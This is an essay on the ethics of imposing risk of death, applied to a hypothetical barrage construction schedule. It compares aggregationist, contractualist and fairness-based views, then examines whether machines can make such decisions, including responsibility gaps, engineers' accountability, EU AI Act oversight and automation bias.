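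*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory that only one repairman can stop. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If she releases the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas, so a manager who wanted to minimize expected deaths would send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, even though this means about nine more expected deaths, because sending him would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

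In a talk, *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson adds that economists are inconsistent about whether one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. Under their standard theory of welfare it cannot, so the theory gives no grounds for taking a rich man's money to help a poor woman if he objects. Risk analysts, however, will let the rich man's gain outweigh a risk that he imposes on her. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because cost-benefit analysts routinely add up different people's gains and losses. But Hansson is right that the poor woman does badly under both approaches.

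### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The best-known alternative to adding up gains and losses across people is *contractualism*, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, for Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare what each person would lose under it with what each would lose under the alternatives. A person's objection fails if every alternative would impose a larger loss on someone else. People may object only on their own behalf, so a thousand people with small complaints cannot combine them to outweigh one person's large complaint.

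In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Fallen equipment is giving him painful electric shocks, and the station can't free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If it waits for the match to finish, he will suffer for an hour. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. Someone who adds up enjoyment and pain across people seems committed to saying that Jones should wait if there are enough viewers.

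Numbers are harder to ignore when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Politika compares Jones's case with one in which a sailor can rescue one person from the rising tide, or two people on another island, but not all three. Each would die if not rescued, so their complaints are equal, and a strict contractualist might have to toss a coin. Many contractualists would rather save the two. They argue that the lone person's claim balances the claim of one of the pair, and that tossing a coin would ignore the second person in the pair. Critics suspect that this argument still relies on counting people. Either way, a contractualist who accepts it has a reason to care about numbers when every option involves deaths, as at the barrage.

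Derek Parfit thought contractualists were wrong to ban pooling, or adding together different people's claims. In one of his cases, a woman called Blue and a million other people will die at 30. We can give Blue forty more years, or give everyone, including Blue, five more. Blue has the largest individual complaint, because she would lose 35 years if we helped everyone. So a contractualist who forbids pooling must help Blue alone, even though the others would together lose five million years of life. Parfit called that conclusion "clearly false", and it is hard to disagree. Alex Voorhoeve and others defend a compromise in which claims may be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. This allows several deaths to outweigh one death without allowing any number of headaches to do so.

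### Before the accident or after it

Jones is already suffering when the station has to decide, whereas a construction company knows only that somebody will probably die. The company can judge its plan *ex ante*, by each person's risk beforehand, or *ex post*, by what finally happens to the people harmed. Scanlon originally favoured judging ex post, but that seems to forbid too much. Suppose a company builds a football stadium with the same workforce and accident rate as the barrage. With 1.6 expected deaths, there is about an 80% chance that at least one builder dies. He would lose his life, while without the stadium each supporter would lose at most some enjoyable afternoons, so it seems that nobody may build the stadium, or almost any other large structure. The barrage is a partial exception, because people would also die if it were not built.

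Elizabeth Ashford and Barbara Fried have both challenged contractualists on how they handle risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes Fried's observation that no conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Even a man who points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. If contractualists can handle only harm that is certain, they have very little to say about how people should behave.

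Johann Frick answers by comparing complaints ex ante, before anyone knows who will die. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. If we compared complaints ex post, once the outcomes were known, we would have to choose the first vaccine, because losing a life is worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick asks us to think about one child, Ann. If a healthy life scores 10, life with a paralysed leg scores 8 and death scores 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 and the second an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. If Ann dies, we can tell her parents that we did what was best for her given what we knew.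 Scanlon has since moved away from his original view and credits Frick's work.

This argument would allow the stadium if the wages are worth the risk to each builder. It does not settle the barrage's schedule, because the slower schedule is safer for the builders but the faster one is safer for everyone else. To choose between them, an ex ante contractualist has to add that we should keep the strongest individual complaint as small as possible, even when that means others must bear a risk.

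Rüger argues that judging ex ante gives too much importance to what we happen to know. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of weak glass. We must choose whether he fires at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.6 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.5 if he fires at the others. An ex ante contractualist would then let him kill the person in the weak box, although the only difference is that we can't see who it is. Rüger concludes that Frick's view pools people's interests after all. Frick can answer that every hostage, asked beforehand, would have chosen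 the same way. That is a good answer when everyone faces the same odds, but builders and farmers face different odds.

Frances Kamm's ambulance case raises another difficulty. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of him when braking would mean that five patients die. James Lenman and others therefore judge general policies by the risks they create, but insist on more protection for a person we know we are about to kill. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving drew a similar line in 2017, when it allowed programming that reduces injuries overall but prohibited offsetting victims against one another.

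Philosophers keep proposing repairs to contractualism. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* recommends discounting complaints by objective risk, rather than by how likely the harm seems to us. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm that people finally suffer and the risk they had to live under. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging ex post, by the final harm, while *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that the ex ante version, which judges by the risk, works only for a small set of stylised cases. An engineer programming contractualism into an optimiser would first have to choose among these versions, and that choice can reverse the optimiser's decision.

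### The barrage, one person at a time

The slower schedule saves 0.8 expected lives among 10,000 builders, and the delay causes about 113 climate deaths. If we spread the climate deaths evenly over 8 billion people, the risks to each person are

$$\frac{0.8}{10{,}000} = \frac{8}{100{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{113}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1.4}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

Each builder's claim is about 5,700 times as strong as anyone else's, so an ex ante contractualist who compares people one at a time should choose the slower schedule, even though about 112 more people will die.

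Climate change affects some people more than others, so assuming the risk is spread evenly understates it for the people most exposed. But assuming the risk is concentrated makes surprisingly little difference.

| Who bears the climate risk | Risk to each person | How many times larger the builder's claim is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 1.4 in 100 million | 5,700 |
| 1 billion people | 1.1 in 10 million | 700 |
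| Niger's 24 million people, with 4% of the deaths | 1.9 in 10 million | 425 |
| 1.4 million people | 8 in 100,000 | 1 |

The claims of people at risk from warming would equal a builder's only if all 113 deaths fell on a group about the size of a large city, and warming is too widespread for that. But a frail old man in a hot city runs a much higher risk than his neighbours, so a planner who knew enough about individuals might find some claims as strong as a builder's.

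Aggregationists will think the comparison permits far too many deaths. With the risk spread over 8 billion people, the delay could cause 640,000 deaths before any bystander's claim matched a builder's. A rule that could allow 640,000 deaths to prevent 0.8 is very hard to accept. Sophia Reibetanz's minefield example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A hundred workers are in a field with one unexploded mine, which will seriously injure one of them unless it is disarmed. Only one person, Z, can disarm it, but doing so will give her pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Z is certain to be harmed, while each worker has a 1% chance of injury, so by this comparison her claim is ten times as strong as any worker's. Yet most people would expect her to disarm the mine.

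Ignoring tiny risks would make matters worse. Hansson reports, without endorsing them, that the usual proposals are to ignore risks of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Either cutoff would count the builder's extra risk and ignore the bystander's, which is about seventy times smaller than the lower cutoff. But a risk of 1 in a million, imposed on everyone alive, would kill about 8,000 people.

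A contractualist can respond better by testing general principles, as Scanlon does. A principle of slowing down clean-energy projects to protect builders would apply to thousands of sites, and each delay adds a little to everybody's risk. After about 5,700 delays like this one, a bystander's total extra risk equals the 8 in 100,000 that one project's builders avoid. By then the delays have saved about 4,500 builders and killed about 640,000 other people. That many projects is plausible, because 5,700 barrages would avoid 5.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a seventh of the world's emissions. Deaths per tonne would fall as emissions did, so it might take more delays, but many builders would work on only one such project. A contractualist who judges the whole policy may therefore agree with the aggregationist about the schedule, while one who judges a single barrage will not.

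Judging ex post also favours the faster schedule, at least for contractualists who would save two people from the tide rather than one. A builder who dies has probably lost more years than a farmer who dies, but if their complaints count as roughly equal, these contractualists would save the larger group.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks when other considerations may override it. He rejects the usual answer, that the total benefit must exceed the total risk, because it lets us endanger one person for another's benefit. Requiring a benefit to the person at risk is too strict. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work, so she could veto it, and other people could veto her drive for the same reason.

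He then allows people to exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may endanger you in the same way and we both gain from the arrangement. Most exchanges are less direct. For example, I may live beside a factory whose products you use, while you live beside one whose products I use. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole social system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. But a society could meet that test even if one class did all the dangerous work and was only marginally better off than it would be outside society. So his final criterion also requires fairness, and allows us to put somebody at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves her better off.

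The risk to the builders could pass this test, because they use electricity, roads and medicines that other people took risks to provide. But the managers who set the schedule mostly work in offices, and the death rate in British construction is more than three times the average for all industries. Whether the arrangement is equitable depends on how well the builders are paid and protected, and whether they have any say in the schedule. Hansson gives no measure of "equitable", so an engineer applying the criterion would face the same problem as with "gross" disproportion in ALARP.

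A farmer in Niger has a stronger complaint under the criterion than the builders. She has caused very little of the warming, gets none of the barrage's electricity, and had no part in any exchange of risks with the people who burn coal. Delaying the barrage prolongs a system that treats her unfairly, while rushing it may treat the builders unfairly. The criterion identifies both wrongs, but Hansson offers no rule for choosing between them when a company cannot put both right. An aggregationist would say that we need to count the lives at stake in exactly these cases.

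### Consent and danger pay

Builders choose their jobs, but Scanlon also gives weight to whether a person had the opportunity to avoid a harm. In his example, officials must dig up hazardous waste near a town. If they warn everyone and fence off the site, they have not wronged a woman who climbs the fence to have a look. A crane operator who takes a dangerous job despite having three other offers is in a somewhat similar position, but a migrant labourer who signs the same contract while in debt to the agent who recruited him is not.

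A company can improve the choice by paying the builders for the risk. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL), a risk of 8 in 100,000 is worth about $1,140. Paying that to all 10,000 builders would cost about $11 million, very little compared with the 113 lives at stake. If the builders understood the risk, could refuse the offer without losing their jobs, and still preferred the money, the faster schedule would be in their interest too. It would then satisfy Frick's argument. An aggregationist would not object to the payment, since it transfers money without adding a death.

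Paying builders in advance for a risk does not help the one who dies. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities are owed compensation afterwards. If the risk was a fair bargain when the builder accepted it, his family seems to have no further claim. Most people would find that harsh, which is a reason to combine the two perspectives, as Lenman does.

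Consent also weakens the case for putting the builders ahead of the climate victims. The builders had some choice and received some pay, while the farmer had no choice and received nothing. If unchosen risks are worse than chosen ones, her small risk deserves extra weight. But it would need about 5,700 times as much weight to equal a builder's risk, and nobody has a convincing way to decide how much extra weight an unchosen risk should get.

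### Named victims

Hansson notes that societies spend far more to save identified people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths. He finds this hard to justify, since the suffering seems the same. He does suggest one argument for it, that we owe more to people the closer our relationship to them, and we may have no relationship at all with someone nobody has identified.

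The argument gives little support to the slower schedule. When the company sets the schedule, nobody knows which builders will die, so they are statistical victims, like the farmers. Knowing the names of all 10,000 builders does little to set them apart, because we also know the names of many people in Niger.

The distinction matters more once work has started. Suppose a diver is trapped under a sluice gate, and freeing him will stop the whole project. If the barrage prevents 226 deaths a year and never makes up the lost output, each lost day of operation means about 0.6 more deaths. If only the number of deaths matters, the company should abandon him when the rescue will take longer than about 39 hours, but hardly anyone would. An aggregationist can reply, as with the rushed schedule, that the site would soon have no workers. That is probably true, but it seems a poor explanation of what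 the company owes the diver.

### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

The company sends the builders up the scaffolding, while other people burn the fossil fuel that kills the farmers. Many philosophers think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Scanlon allows for this view when he suggests that saving others may not justify killing someone. If the company causes the builders' deaths but only fails to prevent the farmers', it has a reason to choose the slower schedule even though more people die in total.

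How strongly the distinction favours the slower schedule depends on who owns the power station that the barrage will replace. If the company owns both, a delay means that its own chimneys emit the extra carbon dioxide, so the distinction supports the slower schedule much less than if the company owned only the barrage. Defenders can accept this, because people often have stricter duties about harm that they cause themselves. But the farmer might reasonably ask why her protection should depend on who owns the power station. A designer who adds steel to a frame has an even weaker excuse, because she causes some of the emissions herself.

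Failing to prevent deaths can also be wrong. Scanlon's own *rescue principle* holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when we could do so at slight or even moderate sacrifice to ourselves. But with the faster schedule, the company would impose part of the sacrifice on its builders as risk, which the rescue principle does not obviously allow.

Some people appeal instead to intention. Under the doctrine of *double effect*, it is always wrong to aim at an innocent person's death, whether as an end or as a means, but it may be permissible to cause one as a side effect. Bombing a weapons factory can therefore be acceptable when bombing civilians to demoralise a country is not, even if the same number of civilians die. The company doesn't aim at anyone's death under either schedule. The barrage would work just as well, and probably sooner, if no builder died, and a delay would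 protect the builders just as well if no farmer died. The doctrine therefore doesn't distinguish between the two schedules, and its usual requirement that the good be in proportion to the harm means that the numbers of lives saved and lost must still be compared.

Scanlon rejects the doctrine anyway. He thinks intentions matter when we assess how somebody deliberated, but not directly when we ask whether an act is permissible. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) makes this harder to accept. One man drops a brick on someone from a tall building, and another drops one without checking whether anybody is below. The moral difference between them seems to be more than a difference in probability. A manager who rushes the work without checking the scaffolding resembles the careless man, even if her accident figures are no worse than a careful manager's.

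### Victims who are not yet born

Some of the people who will die because of a delay do not exist yet, and Parfit raised a puzzle about whether such people can complain. In a version of his example, Mary can have a child in winter, who will have serious ailments but a life worth living, or wait until summer and have a different, healthy child. She chooses winter because she finds summer inconvenient. The choice looks wrong, but the winter child cannot say that it made him worse off, because otherwise he would never have existed. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

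Large projects also affect who is born. A barrage changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and these effects spread widely over several generations. A woman born in 2080 who would not have existed if the barrage had opened on time can hardly claim that the delay harmed her, even if it leads to her death in a heatwave. By the same reasoning, her parents' generation could wreck the climate and leave nobody with a complaint. This is a bigger problem for contractualists, who rely on individual complaints, than for people who just count deaths.

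The problem is smaller for the barrage than it first appears, because many of the people in Bressler's count to 2100 are probably alive already. Someone who dies of heat at 75 in 2090, for example, was born in 2015. The problem matters more for his newer estimate, which runs to 2300 and in which about half of the deaths occur more than a century from now.

Contractualists have tried two main replies. Rahul Kumar argues that we can wrong future people by showing too little respect for whoever they turn out to be, even if we leave no particular person worse off. But it is hard to turn this into a complaint that an actual person can make. Parfit suggested that everyone has impartial reasons to care how well future lives go, whoever lives them. That solves the puzzle, but once impartial reasons count, it is hard to stop people from appealing to totals in other cases. Aggregationists don't face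 the puzzle in this form, because replacing one victim with another leaves the number of deaths unchanged.

Economists also give future victims less weight when they discount later deaths. Parfit objected that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thought that distance in time had no more moral importance than distance in space, and that the usual arguments for discounting were really about other things, such as uncertainty or the likelihood that our successors will be richer. If we are unsure whether a death will occur, we should weight it by its probability, which need not fall by the same percentage every year.

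John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, separates goods from the wellbeing people get from them. An extra sack of grain may well do less good in 2100 if people are richer by then, so it makes sense to discount its value today, but it doesn't follow that a person's life will matter less. The strongest practical argument for discounting is that money invested now might save more lives later. But that is an argument about how to spend the money, and the money helps future people only if somebody invests it for them.

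Discounting future deaths at 3% or 5% a year does not change which schedule for the barrage has the smaller total. If the climate deaths occur sixty years from now on average, a 3% rate reduces the 113 deaths to about 19, and a 5% rate reduces them to about six. Both figures are well above the 0.8 builders' deaths that the delay would prevent. The slower schedule would have the smaller total only if the rate exceeded about 8.6% a year.

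## The case that a machine should not make the decision

Even if an optimiser were right to choose the barrage's faster schedule, some people would object that a person should have made the choice. Philosophers have developed this objection mostly in arguments about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Some of those arguments don't apply to the barrage, because it isn't meant to kill people, but in both cases a machine decides who faces a risk of death.

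### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on the legal scholar John Danaher's blog, sets out one of their two arguments:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can turn moral judgement into a complete list of principles for it to follow.
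2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has support from philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Engineers face the same difficulty when they apply the word "gross" in the ALARP test. The first premise is weaker. Danaher replied that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases without anyone spelling out the principles. His reply has become more convincing since 2015, because today's language models learned to discuss moral problems largely from examples of human writing. They may not be exercising moral judgement when they do so, but the lack of a complete list of principles doesn't show that they can't.

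The other argument is that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as people do. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* attributes this argument to Purves and his colleagues, and disputes it. They argue that anyone who decides whether others live or die should act for the reasons that make the decision right. To act for a reason, you have to see it as a reason, which takes something like a belief or a desire. In their view, a machine has neither, so even when it picks the right option, it doesn't do so for the sake of the people it saves.

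Two managers might both choose the faster schedule, one because the delay would kill 113 people, and the other because her bonus depends on the opening date and she doesn't care who dies. Most of us would want the first manager in charge, even though they made the same decision. Like the second manager, the optimiser doesn't care about the 113 people, though it has no selfish motive.

We distrust the second manager partly because next time her bonus may favour the option that kills more people. An optimiser can fail similarly if its objective doesn't match what its designers wanted, but that is a fault in its choices, and the argument was supposed to work even if its choices were good. Without the prediction about future choices, the objection looks much weaker. Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no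 moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 150 more wrongful ones than the machine. It would be hard to justify those extra attacks to the victims' families by saying that the soldier had better reasons.

Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh their objection. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* likewise finds that the case against the weapons is vulnerable if using them would save lives. Purves and one of those colleagues, Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Michael Skerker. They say that many people find a machine killing a soldier grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a machine or a person does it. They look for the answer in what soldiers owe one another. A builder and the person who draws up the schedule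 have no such specific obligations to each other.

Engineers also rely on formulas, which cannot act for moral reasons. A designer who takes a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from a building code may never think about the fifty people in the building, yet few people think this makes the building immoral. A defender of Purves and his colleagues can say that the committee behind the code did think about those people, and that the designer can depart from the code if it gives a foolish answer. That is a fair reply, but it means that people can supply the moral reasons before the calculation starts. The objection is therefore strongest against a machine that chooses its own objective, and weaker against one whose objective people chose for good reasons.

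### Adam's father

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that handing over a moral decision to a machine is a mistake even if its advice is excellent. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another decade in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app that predicts, very accurately, what a panel of ethics experts would advise. Adam enters the details, follows the app's advice and sleeps soundly.

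Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and with Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, while Adam seems shallow. Sparrow argues that anybody could solve Brian's problem for him, because the answer doesn't depend on who works it out. Adam's dilemma is his own, and if he later feels remorse about what he did, he can't pass it on to the app.

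Sparrow, who draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, thinks that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. A sentence that is profound from someone who has faced a similar choice can be trite when printed on a tea towel. In his view, a machine has not lived a life that could give its words weight, and we can't make sense of guilt ruining its life or forgiveness changing it. So it can be neither wise nor foolish, and it can advise us only as a book can. It also can't face a moral decision of its own, because no decision matters to it the way Adam's matters to him.

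Scheduling the barrage involves both kinds of problem. Estimating how many people a six-month delay would kill is a problem like Brian's, and a manager would be foolish to do it by hand. Deciding whether to expose the builders to more risk to save those people is more like Adam's. Sparrow allows for this overlap, since he says a practical decision becomes a moral one when it could be disastrous for other people. On his view, the manager may use the optimiser's estimate of 113 deaths, but its recommendation doesn't settle what she should do.

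But Adam's story is persuasive largely because the patient is his father. The manager has no such tie to 10,000 builders, and we usually want people in her position to decide impersonally. It would be alarming if a regulator said that the acceptable risk on a building site depended on her own life history. One reason to publish a standard value of a statistical life (VSL) is to keep the answer from varying between officials. Sparrow could reply that the official must still take responsibility for the published figure. That seems right, and it fits his conclusion that the designers or users of a machine remain responsible for what it does. But this responsibility doesn't show that they must work out every answer themselves. Sparrow admits that his case rests on "a long, and controversial, chain of arguments".

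Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that a machine that isn't an agent may do what a person should not, because moral rules against killing apply only to agents. If I push a man off a bridge because his body will stop a runaway trolley and save five people, many would say I have wronged him. If a gust of wind blows him off, no moral rule has been broken, and only the result can be judged. They think the same is true of a machine without moral agency. So if it would be wrong for a manager to impose the rushed schedule on her builders, she could perhaps let an optimiser do it.

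The problem with this argument is that a person turns the machine on. If I point a giant fan at the man on the bridge and it blows him off, I am responsible for his fall. Likewise, a manager who runs an optimiser knowing that it will choose the rushed schedule has imposed that schedule herself. The argument works better if she has no idea what the machine will choose, but then she has a reason not to find out.

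### Machines that cannot suffer

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether something that feels nothing could be morally accountable. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. It gives to charity without feeling kindness and kills without feeling guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are already a little like this, in the tasks where they replace people, and that neither they nor the zombies are moral agents. Her argument has four steps:

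1. A moral agent has to be accountable, which means being able to recognise other people's claims and answer for ignoring them.
2. Recognising those claims requires an understanding of what it is like to suffer harm.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain has that understanding.
4. We have no good evidence that algorithms feel anything, so we should not treat them as moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She says the person's aching arms are only part of an instruction to the robot, not a reason for it to help. She also thinks instructions can capture morality only roughly. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse who vaccinates a child often makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always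 be another case that nobody thought of.

Her third step is the most doubtful. Véliz points out that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. Yet courts regularly convict psychopaths, and few people think that a murderer should escape blame because he felt nothing for his victim. He seems to deserve blame if he knew that killing was wrong and could have stopped himself. Véliz can answer that even a psychopath knows what pain feels like and minds going to prison, while an optimiser does neither.

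Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave the best-known defence of agency without a mind in 2004. They call an agent accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of that result, and responsible only if it also had the right intentions. So a machine could be a moral agent, and accountable for a death, without anybody having to blame it. Véliz objects that identifying a source isn't yet a moral judgement, because a hurricane can also be the source of a death. Unlike a hurricane, an optimiser has an objective that engineers can correct. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should build them to understand and respond to human blame.

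That would help stop the same thing from happening again, which is one purpose of blame. It would do little for a dead builder's family, who may also want an explanation, an apology and compensation from someone who cares about what happened. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot would lose nothing it values. She also worries that if people blame the algorithm, the people who designed, bought and supervised it will escape blame. This is her strongest point, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. It means that the company could still use the optimiser, as long as somebody answers for its choice.

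### The lift on the 34th floor

When a machine makes the decision, it may be difficult to find a person who is responsible for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The paper had little impact at first. Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but there is now a large literature on it.

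Matthias starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only if they had enough control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the instructions. You are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because you had no reason to expect that. But a machine that learns changes its own rules while it is running, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias concludes that nobody is to blame for this one because nobody could have predicted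 it.

A system on the barrage that looks harmless could create the same problem. Suppose a program rearranges the night shifts every week, learning from past delays. One night it puts two crews under the same crane, and a load falls on one of them. The software company might truthfully say that its program worked as designed and had learned the pattern on site, and the site manager might truthfully say that she could see the rota but not the reasons for it.

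A system like that is quite different from an optimiser with a written objective and fixed limits. If an engineer tells a program to minimise total deaths and it recommends a rushed schedule, people can read the objective and ask her why she chose it. The gap is therefore narrower for the simplest machines that could make this tradeoff, if somebody records who set the objective and limits.

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* argues that the history of lifts should reassure us. A century ago, operators opened the doors and worked the lever. When lifts became automatic, responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or the passenger, and no gap in responsibility appeared. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because those lifts, unlike Matthias's, followed fixed instructions.

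A better reply to Matthias is that the site manager could decide whether to let an unpredictable program arrange dangerous work, even though she couldn't predict which crew would be under the crane. We blame drunk drivers even though they couldn't have predicted whom they would hit. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell, but there is usually a safer way to draw up a shift rota.

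Some parts of the gap are easier to close than others. A European Commission report on driverless vehicles distinguishes between having nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay for it. Insurance can cover payment, but it can't provide somebody to blame, and explanation is harder if the program can't produce one. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of this debate repeats older disputes about the role of feelings such as resentment in holding people responsible. Matthias told the Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap would mean tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from his original complaint, because a company that can escape the rules leaves victims with nobody to hold to account even if everyone knows who was responsible.

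### A decision that nobody has to live with

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most people in this debate want to close. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which meeting one moral obligation means sacrificing another. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old may have good reasons to choose the younger patient, but the older one still had a claim to her help. Bernard Williams compared this with a conflict between desires. If you want to visit both Aruba and New York and can go to only one, you may still regret missing the other. Conflicting beliefs are different, because if you believe that you married on a Friday and the calendar shows that it was a Saturday, the old belief disappears.

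Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. We can persuade ourselves that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it over often just moves the suffering to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users from seeing horrible material by looking at it themselves. A machine doesn't suffer, so Danaher thinks some machines can reduce the suffering by taking over some tragic choices, but only if we don't then search for a person to blame.

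He is right that guilt can be cruel and useless. The barrage's manager faces a tragic choice between schedules, and if she chooses well, it would do no good for her to spend the rest of her life blaming herself for a builder's death. But her guilt is a small harm compared with the deaths under either schedule, so sparing her from it can't justify using a machine that chooses even slightly worse.

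Some of that discomfort is useful. A manager who dreads phoning a builder's family after a fatal accident has a reason to look for a third option, such as better scaffolding or a safer crane. An optimiser chooses only among the options people give it. Danaher recognises the related danger that people who hand over too many choices may lose the ability to make them. His argument for handing over choices is strongest when the options really are fixed, as they are for a doctor with two similar patients and one ventilator, though tossing a coin may be as good as anything else there.

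He also gives the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field between them. The arbitrator's decision can settle the matter partly because both farmers agreed to accept it. Neither the builders nor the people threatened by climate change have agreed to accept an optimiser's decision.

### Who signs the drawings

Professional engineering deals with the responsibility gap by requiring a named person to answer for the design. In the United States, where the states license engineers, a licensed engineer in *responsible charge* must closely direct and supervise the work before putting her seal on it, even if software was used. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgement. The National Society of Professional Engineers accepts AI as a tool but expects a licensed engineer to stay in responsible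 charge. In Britain, the designer's duty to reduce risks to builders falls on people and companies, however they produced the design.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other European safety laws already cover.

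Even then, Article 14 may not apply to the barrage's schedule. The Act's list includes safety components used in running the electricity supply, so it could cover an AI system that operates a power station's safety equipment. It probably doesn't cover a program that only chooses beam sizes or a construction timetable. For those decisions, the engineer's signature may be the main safeguard.

### Checking what the machine did

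A signature identifies the person to blame, but that person may have had no control over the decision. Matthias raised this problem in 2004 with the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He considered having a human expert check each result, but pointed out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available.

Engineers are in a better position than that, because checking a design is often much easier than finding it. An optimiser may try a million combinations of beams, a search no engineer could repeat, but she can calculate separately whether the frame it recommends meets the code. Her signature can then give her real control over the risk of collapse. She will find it much harder to tell whether the program missed a better frame, or whether a delay would kill 113 people rather than 20 or 300. She may have nothing to compare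 the program's answer with on the tradeoff between builders and climate victims.

People also check less carefully when a machine has already given an answer. Danaher cites several studies in which people deferred to a machine's recommendation to save themselves effort. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the very experienced ones fell from 82% to about 46%. An engineer checking a steel frame can often do a calculation where a radiologist has to judge by eye. But the radiologists were also qualified people doing their own job, and their expertise only partly protected them from the wrong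 suggestions.

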